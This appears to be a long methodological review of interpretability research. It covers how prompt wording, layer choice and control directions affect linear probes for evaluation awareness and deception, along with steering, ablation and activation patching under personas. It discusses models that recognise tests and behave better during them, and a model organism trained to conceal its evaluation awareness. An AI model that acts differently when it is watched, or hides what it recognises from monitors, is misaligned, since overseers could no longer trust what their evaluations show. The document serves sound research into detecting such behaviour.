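Most studies of framing use one prompt, or a few, to represent each framing. With only one prompt per framing, an experiment can't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the wording. If a probe gives different results after a judgement prompt and a role prompt, the cause may be the framing, but it may also be a difference in the prompts' length, tone or vocabulary.

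Adding more test questions doesn't solve this problem. A thousand questions under one prompt give a precise measurement for that prompt, but the experimenter has still sampled only one of the prompts they could have written. Psychologists have discussed the same mistake since 1973, when Herbert Clark criticised language studies that treated a sample of words as if it were the whole language.

### Evaluation awareness

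The best measurements of wording effects are of evaluation awareness, a model's internal sign that someone is testing it. Developers care about this because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better during it than in ordinary use.

The standard probe comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. One of their training sets consists of questions to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, such as whether it is aware of undergoing an evaluation, with either "(A)" for yes or "(B)" for no placed in the model's turn. The probe's direction is the difference of means at the answer letter. They test the probe on texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which are labeled as belonging to testing or to deployment (ordinary use), and average its scores over all the tokens of each text.

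Nguyen and colleagues built probes from six training sets at each of the model's 80 layers and kept the best layer for each set. The six AUROCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.829, so the choice of training prompts made a large difference even within one model. The best probe was built from the test benchmark's own data, and the one built from the yes-or-no questions had an AUROC of 0.816.

Other researchers then used this kind of score to compare models of different sizes. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found higher scores in the larger ones. They left out the Qwen family, whose scores didn't follow the trend, and suggested those models might have seen the benchmarks in training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With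 Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and found no steady increase. In Qwen 2.5, the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest.

### Thirty-six wordings around the same text

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tests how much such results depend on the prompt. It uses six evaluation prompts, which announce a test such as a benchmark, a certification or a trial under human supervision. It also uses six deployment prompts, which describe ordinary use such as a private chat, a production service or an agent halfway through a job. Combining each evaluation prompt with each deployment prompt gives 36 pairs.

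For every pair, Noël placed the same task texts, identical to the byte, under both prompts and took the difference of means. The resulting direction then had to separate the 400 test texts that the earlier studies used. Its score is

max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|,

so an AUROC of 0.7 and an AUROC of 0.3 both give 0.2. The main comparison uses four Qwen2.5 models. In these three examples, the evaluation prompt is always the one that says supervisors are watching the session, and only the deployment prompt changes.

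| Deployment prompt | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Larger models appeared more aware of being tested with the agent prompt, but less aware with the private chat prompt. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94.

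With only four models, every correlation from −1 to +1 is equally likely if the scores are normally distributed and unrelated to size, so a wide spread over 36 pairs is no surprise. To check whether the trends were noise from the choice of test texts, Noël calculated them separately on two halves of the texts. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.874 after correction for the smaller samples. Each wording gives a repeatable trend for these four models, but the check doesn't show that the same wording would give the same trend in other models.

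Noël later repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlations between model size and score were again sometimes negative and sometimes positive, ranging from −0.62 to above 0.99 in Qwen3 and from −0.84 to above 0.99 in OLMo-2. Most were positive in all three families (58% in Qwen2.5, 67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2). Scores may therefore rise weakly with size, but a study that used only one wording could easily find that they fall.

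### Directions from different wordings

The directions also depend on the wording. Noël measured this in ten models from four families. Two directions from the same pair of prompts but different halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.3749, which corresponds to an angle of about 68°.

The near-perfect agreement within a pair mostly follows from the design. Each task text appears under both prompts, so the subtraction cancels most of what the text contributes and leaves the difference between the prompts. The direction from a single task text had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. In Manek's released training pairs, where the questions themselves vary in wording, a single pair gave a cosine of only 0.138.

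Noël also found that about 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the prompt pairs, while 40% was specific to the evaluation prompt and 32% to the deployment prompt. The average of 0.3749 includes pairs of directions that share one of their two prompts, which makes them more alike. The percentages imply that two directions with no prompt in common would have a cosine of about 0.27.

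These directions come from activations averaged over the whole prompt, including the words that announce the evaluation, so different vocabulary could explain part of the gap. But when Noël used only the last token, the average cosine between different pairs was still low, at 0.3520. Directions with a low plain cosine may still rank texts alike, though, so the reversed trends in the scores are stronger evidence that the wording matters.

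Wording doesn't always have such a large effect. Poulis and colleagues compared short judgement instructions and found that they gave closely aligned directions. Those instructions are all requests for the same kind of verdict, while a private chat and a half-finished agent task have little in common except that neither is a test.

### How much of a score belongs to the model

Noël used generalizability theory to measure how far a score depends on the model rather than the prompt. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for tests of people. If an exam has several examiners, a student's mark depends on the student, the examiner, the questions, and how these combine. In Noël's analysis, the models correspond to the students, the wordings to the examiners, and the test texts to the questions.

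Wording and model interact when a change in wording affects some models' scores differently from others'. For example, a wording that adds 0.05 to one model's score and subtracts 0.05 from another's may reverse their ranking, whereas a wording that adds 0.05 to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged.

Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The interaction between wording and model was 13.4 times as large as that between text and model. Different wordings also produced very different rankings of the models. Kendall's W was 0.066, on a scale where 1 means that all the rankings agree and 0 means that there is no agreement among them.

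The reliability coefficient combines these quantities. With k wordings and n blocks of texts, it is

R = M / (M + W/k + I/n + E/(kn)),

where M is the variance between models, W the interaction of wording and model, I the interaction of texts and model, and E the remaining error. R approaches 1 when the ranking would hold for other wordings and texts, and it is near 0 when the ranking is mostly an accident of the ones chosen. A common standard is 0.80.

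More wordings shrink W/k and more texts shrink I/n, so it is better to increase whichever has the larger interaction. If M is 1, Noël's reported coefficients correspond to about 47 for W, 3.4 for I and 4.6 for E.

| Wordings | Blocks of texts | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 47 + 3.4 + 4.6) | 0.018 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 / (1 + 47) | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 / (1 + 4.7 + 0.85 + 0.12) | 0.15 |
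| Unlimited | 4 | 1 / (1 + 0.85) | 0.541 |

The row for ten wordings extends the same arithmetic, and the other three coefficients are Noël's. Unlimited texts would barely raise the coefficient, because the 47 would stay in the denominator. The 47 disappears with unlimited wordings, but the coefficient is still limited to 0.541 because there are only four blocks of texts.

The coefficient can be low even if the probe works, because the four models may be about equally aware of evaluations, in which case no instrument could rank them reliably. After averaging over all the wordings, their scores differed by only 0.023, compared with 0.102 in the published results for the same models. The coefficient applies only to comparisons between models, so it doesn't show how well a probe works on different prompts within one model.

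The exact values also depend on the model family. In a second calculation that treated the families alike, the coefficient was 0.012 for Qwen2.5, 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2. In all three families, the interaction between wording and model was larger than the differences between models.

How many wordings a study needs therefore depends on how much its models differ. Noël estimates about nine if the differences are as large as the published scores suggest, and ten for OLMo-2 based on that family's own results. A stricter calculation, which accounts for the 36 pairs reusing the same twelve prompts, gives 56 evaluation prompts. For the small differences in Qwen2.5, adding wordings is not enough to reach 0.80 unless the study also adds texts.

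### Control directions

A probe's score also needs a baseline. In the test set, the texts labelled as testing are mostly multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, while those labelled as deployment are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to testing, and "write" and "message" to deployment. Any direction related to format could therefore score well.

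Even an arbitrary direction gets some separation from such data. A random direction in d dimensions captures on average 1/d of the squared distance between the two class means, and also 1/d of the total variance within the classes. The factor 1/d cancels, which leaves

s² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ),

where s is the gap between the average scores in standard deviations, δ is the difference between the class means, and tr(Σ) is the total variance within the classes. If the classes differed along only one direction, this ratio would be tiny in a space with thousands of dimensions. Testing and deployment texts differ in so many ways that the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, and Noël observed 0.599. Choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers raises the score further.

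Noël therefore built control directions that keep everything about the method except the concept. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers in training pair i, the control is

d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

with each sᵢ chosen at random as +1 or −1. About half the pairs then point the wrong way, so the direction no longer has a consistent meaning. It goes through the same choice of layer as the real direction.

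On four Qwen2.5 models from Manek's study, each tested with two possible prompt formats, these controls reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the controls averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. One model beat its controls by at least two standard deviations with only one format, and two other models did so with only the other format.

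Nguyen and colleagues had also used a random control, which had an AUROC of only 0.517. But they applied it at the layer where the real probe worked best. The comparison shows that the trained direction is better at that layer, but it underestimates how well a random control could score by luck if they had searched all 80 layers for its best result.

The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. Noël also tested refusal directions, which separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Across both concepts, only three of eleven model-concept combinations exceeded their controls by two standard deviations. The refusal probes had AUROCs near 1, which leaves little room above any control, so a narrow margin doesn't mean they are uninformative.

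### Whether wording explains the published disagreement

The trends that Chaudhary and Manek reported both lie within the range of Noël's 36 correlations, and Noël concludes that wording caused their disagreement. Noël's experiment shows that wording can reverse a trend, but wording may not explain this disagreement, because the two earlier studies seem to have used the same wording. Both describe a training set of 203 synthetic pairs that apparently comes from Nguyen's project.

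The two studies also tested different models. They share only the Gemma and Llama families, and used different generations of each. They may have formatted the prompts differently too. When Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the default template gave a much higher peak score than the other two.

Details of the procedure can matter more than the wording. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers and tokens they included. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single component. At one point in the project, changing the invisible characters that end each line reversed a main result.

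The trend Chaudhary reported also remained after the only correction Noël could apply. Subtracting the score expected by chance when choosing the best layer lowered the correlation with model size from +0.600 to +0.561. Comparing the trend with control directions would have required running all 15 models.

Noël's study is a preprint by a single author, and its main reliability figures come from four models with at most 7 billion parameters. The replications add only ten models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Each direction is also a difference of means from a single pair of prompts, and training a probe on many wordings at once might work much better. If the percentages above hold for new prompts, averaging all 36 directions would raise the part common to all wordings from 27% to about 70%. That common part could still reflect something other than evaluation, such as a warning tone in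 all the evaluation prompts.

### Evaluation or the look of a benchmark

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, tested one such alternative directly by varying a prompt's purpose (evaluation or deployment) independently of its format (structured or casual). Structured evaluation prompts came from benchmarks such as MMLU, and casual deployment prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT. For the structured deployment prompts, a language model rewrote the users' requests as benchmark questions. The casual evaluation prompts were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

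One probe was trained only on the usual contrast between benchmarks and casual requests. The other, the paired probe, was trained on all four groups. Both are logistic regressions on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
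| First lines of test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained in the usual way classified prompts by their format in every group. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched prompt lengths across the two training groups. Formality doesn't seem to explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the users' requests as evaluations when they were rewritten in an academic style without the benchmark format.

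The probe's results on the rewritten requests are less clearly mistakes. A multiple-choice question with four options looks like a test, and nothing in the model's input indicates that it started as a user's request. The probe may have correctly detected that the model represents the text as an evaluation, even though the label, which is based on the text's origin, is different.

This also makes the success of the paired probe hard to interpret. The first lines of MuTual dialogues give little sign that anyone is testing the model, yet the probe classified all of them as evaluations. It may have learned to recognise the datasets, since the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. It also classified none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, as evaluations. If it had learned a general sign of being tested, it would probably have flagged at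 least some of them. A better test would use prompts from a source left out of training.

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025), rewording also changed the readings of the probe by Nguyen and colleagues. For each of 371 role-play prompts, a language model wrote seven versions that sounded more natural, and the researchers kept the one with the highest deployment score if that score was higher than the original's. The share of prompts that the probe classified as deployment rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Some increase was certain because the researchers used the probe's scores to select the versions, but the probe still classified most prompts as evaluation.

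Xiong and colleagues also found that several models gave fewer deceptive answers to the new versions, which they attribute to evaluation awareness. But at least one rewrite changes the speaker as well as the style. The original prompt casts the model as an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague. In the rewrite, a user describes being in that employee's position and asks for advice. A model might spread rumours when playing a role but refuse to help a user spread them, whether or not it suspects a test.

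### Labels from the model's own behaviour

All these experiments label a text by its source, although the same text may look like a test to one model and not to another. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared a probe's results with what the models said. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts that tell the model it is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer separated users' requests from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

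Within the benchmark prompts, however, the probe's score was almost unrelated to whether the model's output showed awareness of a test. The strongest rank correlation was below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction correlated at least as strongly. At least 93.9% of the outputs showed no sign of awareness, which left little variation for the scores to correlate with.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created a label that doesn't depend on the model mentioning the test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. When the system prompt announced an evaluation, the share of answers with the sign rose from 5.0% to 94.3% on HarmBench and from 14.8% to 62.1% on real users' requests. The model therefore produces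 the sign in response to the idea of evaluation, at least when a prompt states it.

None of the ten linear probes built from the original model reliably predicted the section sign. Four of the probes came from different sets of contrasting prompts and six from reasoning in which the model had mentioned a test, so the failure isn't limited to one wording. However, the additional training could have changed the relevant direction, and the probes were not updated afterward. The experiment also assumes that the sign still indicates recognition in each individual answer.

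### Varying the instructions for deception probes

For deception, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* varied the honest and dishonest instructions that surround a true statement in the method of Zou and colleagues. The researchers had a language model write 57 pairs of instructions. Of these, 34 express the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways:

- Identity pairs describe what the model is, for example "an AI designed to be fundamentally truthful" or "fundamentally deceptive".
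- Role pairs give it a job, such as providing accurate or inaccurate information.
- Instruction pairs give a command, such as "Always tell the truth" or "Always tell lies".
- The others combine these forms, repeat them, make them longer or use instructions from earlier work.

Another 16 pairs each target a type of deception, such as a white lie, a bluff or an omission, and seven controls target behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking.

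The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, true statements, layers and tokens. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much each choice contributed to the differences in AUROC.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of true statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

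The instructions accounted for almost the same share in two quite different models, which is reassuring, but the percentages depend on which alternatives the researchers included. They tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 in Gemma, and a wider range would probably have increased the layer's share. The instructions also differ in more than wording, since telling a white lie and inventing a source are different acts. The 71% therefore combines the effect of expressing one concept differently with the effect of choosing another concept. Noël's evaluation prompts come closer to isolating the effect of wording, although they too describe different kinds of test.

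Choosing better instructions improved any single probe only modestly. On ten sets of Gemma's own answers, the usual instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best general-purpose pair of instructions, chosen on separate answers, gave 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 deception types for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is too high because the best type was chosen using the test answers.

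To check the choice of instructions on new answers, the researchers split each dataset in half. The probe that did best on one half also did best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. In a separate test on synthetic answers, the probe for each type of deception beat the usual probe on 12 of the 16 types. So matching the instructions to the expected type of deception seems to help, though not in every case.

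The largest gain was on lies about known facts under pressure, where instructions about convenient falsehoods raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. In one such example, the model speaks for Boeing and admits that the company knew about a software fault. The usual probe flags this true answer as deceptive, perhaps because it departs from the role. That would be the same compliance problem that appeared in the tests on role-played answers. Probes trained directly on the answers in each dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, although such probes can also learn features peculiar to a dataset.

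### Comparing framings with several wordings each

The same reasoning applies to judgement and role framings. A sound comparison needs several wordings of each, all used with the same statements. Suppose that the AUROC varies between wordings of one framing with a standard deviation of 0.08. With k independent wordings per framing, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

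0.08 × √(2/k).

With one wording per framing, the standard error of the difference between framings is about 0.11, so a difference of 0.10 between judgement and role could easily come from the wording. With eight wordings per framing, the standard error is 0.04, and the same difference would be two and a half standard errors. A study with one wording per framing can't estimate the standard deviation of 0.08 across wordings.

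This formula holds only if the wordings are independent. Noël's 36 pairs reuse twelve prompts, and treating them as 36 separate wordings would have more than doubled the calculated reliability of the full design, which was only 0.257. Researchers should therefore report how many prompts they wrote as well as how many combinations they tested.

Researchers should also report the result for every wording, since an average can hide a reversal like the one between the agent and private chat prompts. If they select the best wording or layer, they need to use separate data for that choice and put a control direction through the same selection. They should also report the chat template, the tokens and the rule for choosing the layer, because such details changed the scores considerably.

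Studies that question the model directly face the same problem, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows a simple remedy. It asks in 20 different ways whether a conversation came from an evaluation, and uses the share of yes answers as the score. Three of the questions avoid mentioning evaluation, in case the word influences the answer. Averaging makes the score less dependent on any one question, but it can't remove a bias that all the questions share.

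The most informative test would be to train a probe on some wordings and test it on others. If a probe trained on several judgement wordings works on new judgement wordings but fails on role wordings, the failure must come from a general difference between the two framings. If it also fails on new judgement wordings, there is no reason yet to attribute the failure to the role.

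## Intervening on probe directions under different framings

Testing a probe on new wordings shows what its readings depend on, but not whether the model uses the information. Later layers may leave much of the information in the activations unused, so even a probe with an AUROC of 1 could be reading something that has no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

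### What each intervention can establish

In this table, h is an activation and u is a direction of length 1.

| Intervention | New activation | What a change in output suggests | Why no change is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αu | A push along u is enough to change the output | The push may be too weak or at the wrong layer |
| Removal | h − (u · h)u | The model needed what lay along u | Other directions may carry the same information |
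| Swapping | The activation from another prompt | The new activation carries something that affects the output | Later layers may get the information from other tokens |

Suppose a model outputs "yes" when the first two coordinates of an activation add up to more than 0, and the third coordinate has no effect. Prompts whose correct answer is "yes" have the activation (1, 1, 1), and the others have (−1, −1, −1). A probe on any one coordinate can therefore separate the two groups perfectly. Steering along the third coordinate doesn't change the output, because the model doesn't use it even though a probe can decode the answer from it. The model does use the first coordinate, but setting it to 0 on a "yes" prompt gives (0, 1, 1), and the output is still "yes" because the sum is 1. Steering by −3 along the first coordinate instead changes the sum from 2 to −1, which flips the output.

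Steering can also mislead, because a large push may produce activations that no real prompt would. Swapping avoids this, but it replaces thousands of numbers at once, so it can't show which direction mattered. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes swapping as a test of whether an activation from the original statement is sufficient to restore the original response when the statement is reworded.

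### A preference probe that follows the role

The most detailed experiments on steering across roles are about preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and let each model choose which to complete. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, with a higher utility meaning a stronger preference. They trained a linear probe to predict this utility from an activation near the end of the prompt, using activations recorded without a character prompt.

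The probes' predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen on new tasks, and at 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of training. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which mainly represents a task's content, did worse. The activations therefore seem to contain more information about the preference than the task's subject does.

Next, they had Gemma play Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty. They took 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless task on the same topic, and prefilled an answer that fulfilled each request. On average, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 lower than the harmless ones for the ordinary assistant, but 1.15 higher for Kross. The text-embedding probe's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative.

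This reversal appeared only in Gemma at the end of the prefilled answer. In Gemma at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both positions, the difference shrank towards zero but did not change sign.

The same probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it was trained on tasks. In Gemma, the average scores for true and false statements were about 1.9 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores are normally distributed. When the prompt described the model as a compulsive liar, the gap reversed to −1.84 standard deviations, or an AUROC of about 0.10. But an instruction to lie also reversed the gap for the text-embedding probe, so the words of the prompt may explain part of this effect.

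Subtler changes of role also changed the scores. Gilg and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about the character's interests. Of 50 tasks, the one matching the new interest showed the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

### Transfer to six characters

Gilg and colleagues remeasured Gemma's utilities for six characters: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, Kross, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They ran the assistant's probe on each character's activations and compared its predictions with the simple guess that the character likes whatever the assistant likes.

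The probe was more accurate than this guess for all six characters. Kross's preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, but the assistant probe's predictions correlated with Kross's preferences at +0.24. When the researchers trained a probe on each character and tested it on every other, all 42 combinations showed the same advantage. The probe's predictions therefore don't just reflect the assistant's own preferences.

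The sharing is far from complete, though. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's preferences. When a probe trained on one of the six characters was applied to another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training character's preferences, but only 0.43 with the active character's. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas", while the later version says only that some preference information transfers.

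The probes transferred even though their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.09. Training on four characters instead of one, with the number of training tasks held at 2,000, raised the average correlation for a character left out of training from 0.49 to 0.71.

### Steering the characters' choices

Gilg and colleagues steered the assistant's choice between two tasks by adding its preference direction to the tokens of the first task and subtracting it from the tokens of the second. They did this at layer 23. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the average length of an activation, the assistant's probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99%, while a random direction had no effect.

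The average probability across the six characters rose from about 5% to 95%, and the smallest rise was 81 percentage points. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. Gilg and colleagues chose the range of steering strengths after looking at the results, but the effect is so large that this probably matters little.

Steering also helps answer the objection that the direction tracks compliance with the character prompt. Kross chose the harmless task when its tokens received a positive push, whereas pushing a compliance direction should have made him choose the harmful task regardless of which task's tokens received the push. The researchers acknowledge that the push may make a task more salient rather than more attractive.

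In open-ended conversation, the same push had different effects in different roles. It raised a judge's average rating of Kross's evilness from 3.14 to 4.9, while the assistant's stayed at about 1. The direction therefore doesn't encode evil as such. (In the chakras conversation, too, the effect of steering depended on context.)

### The exceptions in Qwen

The steering results don't extend to Qwen. At the layer used to compare the two models, the Qwen probe predicted utilities slightly better than the Gemma probe (0.946 against 0.874), but steering moved Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Increasing the steering strength up to 40-fold moved Qwen's choices by 5 to 17 points, with no clear trend.

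This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks at six layers. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and this may make it harder to steer with a single direction. The result still shows that good decoding doesn't guarantee effective steering, but given these limits it can't show that Qwen ignores the information.

Probes also failed to transfer between the ordinary Qwen assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. The assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the assistant's. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the failure, because a probe from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better than the simple guess for all eleven fine-tuned characters tested. Possible causes are Qwen's size, its architecture, the character and the training recipe.

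The evidence therefore best supports the conclusion that, in Gemma, one probe direction can influence the choices of very different prompted characters, while its readings partly follow the active character's preferences.

### Removing a direction

Removing this direction hardly changed Gemma's choices, which suggests that they didn't depend on it. 98% to 99% stayed the same, even at layer 23, where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same.

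Gilg and colleagues suggest that other directions carry enough information for the model to choose without this one, as in the three-coordinate example. In support, they found a second, perpendicular direction that predicted preferences under various character prompts about as well as the first (median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58). To test this, they would need to remove several directions at once. The random result is odd because a random direction usually carries very little of an activation, so the comparison deserves some caution.

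A forum post describing a small experiment argues that removing a direction is the decisive test for safety probes, because removal shows whether the direction is necessary for a behaviour, while steering shows only that it is sufficient to change the behaviour. The experiment covered refusal and sycophancy, with directions found by difference of means or logistic regression. The post reports that steering worked with every direction, but removal gave mixed results.

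| Behaviour and model | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama-3 | Less refusal | Less refusal |
| Refusal, Gemma-2 | 3 points more refusal | Less refusal |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3 | Less sycophancy | No effect |
| Refusal, Mistral-7B | Failed | Failed at three of four stages of training |

The post attributes the failures of the difference of means to confounders. Suppose axis 1 is the prompt's length and axis 2 is what the model uses to decide whether to refuse. If harmful prompts in the training data are also much longer, the difference of means might be (10, 1), which is mostly length. A harmful prompt of ordinary length lies at (0, 1). Removing the direction from this prompt leaves about (−0.1, 0.99), so the model still refuses. Subtracting twice the difference of means gives (−20, −1), and the model stops refusing.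 A direction from role-play could fail in the same way, with the instruction as the confounder instead of length.

To reduce the confounder, the experimenter removed the main direction of variation within each class before computing the difference of means. In Gemma-2, removing the resulting direction lowered refusals by 17 percentage points. The post also proposes using the original direction only if its cosine similarity with the corrected one is at least 0.80. But the experimenter chose this threshold using the same data that it sorted correctly, so the threshold needs testing on new models and behaviours.

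The post acknowledges that two behaviours in a few model families are a small sample and that later layers may rebuild what the experimenter removes. It also claims that every direction detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but it lists 0.49 for one of the Mistral directions. Removing a direction is too strict as the only test of whether the model uses it, because the behaviour can stay the same when the model has other sources for the same information.

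### Swapping activations between framings

Gilg and colleagues also swapped activations to find where Gemma represents its choice. They gave Gemma the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. If that activation encodes a choice of the second task, for example, Gemma should choose whichever task is second in the receiving run. Swapping the activation at all layers flipped the choice in 57% of 9,611 cases.

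Swapping one layer at a time had almost no effect up to layer 24, flipped more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect again at layer 35. Probes could still predict preferences from the same token well after layer 35, but changing the information there comes too late to affect the choice.

In a follow-up on a smaller set, the swap flipped 84% of choices when both prompts contained the same tasks, and still flipped 31% when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks. The activation therefore seems to encode both the position of the chosen task and something about the task itself.

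*StateSwap* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) swapped activations between two framings of a multiple-choice question. One prompt asked for the correct options and the other for the wrong ones. Both ended with an added token that did not appear in the model's training data. The swap replaced the activation at this token with the one from the other prompt, in the layers where the two framings were easiest to separate. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after the swap, on part of the MMLU exam and a set of Chinese medical questions.

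| Model and questions | Asked for correct options | Asked for wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medical | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 |
| GLM-4-9B, MMLU | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 |
| GLM-4-9B, medical | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 |

The table shows net gains, so it understates how many predictions the swap flipped. The swap corrected some wrong answers but also made a smaller number of right answers wrong. Replacing the values at the same token with random ones made the output much less like the original, while a swap at the last ordinary token barely changed it.

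Swapping the activation between prompts raised accuracy in both directions, so the swap doesn't simply transfer the framing. If the activation carried only the instruction to look for wrong options, moving it to the other prompt should have lowered accuracy. The scoring may contribute to the gain. Each framing has two wordings, and a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right with both. A swap that made the model's answers to the two wordings agree more often could raise the score without raising average accuracy across the wordings. The method is also sensitive to the added token's position. When Gao and colleagues moved the token away from the end of the prompt, over 95% of the outputs were incoherent or invalid.

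Similar activations can have very different effects. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports that swapping late-layer activations between two contexts in Llama made over 95% of the top ten predicted tokens match the source context, even though the activations were only moderately far apart. This is less surprising in late layers, which are near the output, because a single activation there almost determines the next token.

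A swap can also disrupt the model in a way that happens to favour the expected answer. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) controls for this by taking the activation from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly and inserting it into two versions of a scenario, one where the constraint applies and one where it doesn't. The swap passes only if it changes the decision substantially in the first version and not in the second.

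### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

Swaps can also help explain why a model responds to a framing. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied this in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each. They asked Gemma-3-4B whether the actions were justified and subtracted its logit for "No" from its logit for "Yes". Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

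Compared with the condemning version, the sympathetic one raised the difference by an average of 12.18 in the instruction-tuned model but only 0.04 in the base model. Yet probes distinguished the two framings with 97% accuracy in the tuned model and 92% in the base model.

To measure whether the framing pushes the model towards an answer, Konrad and colleagues computed

ρ = cos(S − C, w_Yes − w_No),

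where S and C are the average final-token activations for the sympathetic and condemning versions, and w_Yes and w_No are the vectors the model uses to calculate the two logits. A positive ρ means that sympathetic wording moves the activation towards "Yes". At layer 25, ρ was 0.31 in the tuned model and 0.04 in the base model, which is 8.4 times smaller before rounding.

The value of 0.31 is more informative than the ratio. In the tuned model, even unrelated word pairs such as "cat" and "dog" reached 0.03 to 0.05, so the base model's value is about what noise would produce, and dividing by such a small number makes the ratio unstable. A high ρ also doesn't guarantee a large effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a ρ of 0.25, but its answers shifted by only 3.60.

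The causal test swaps the final-token activation between the two framings and measures how much of the difference in answers the swap recovers,

R = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt).

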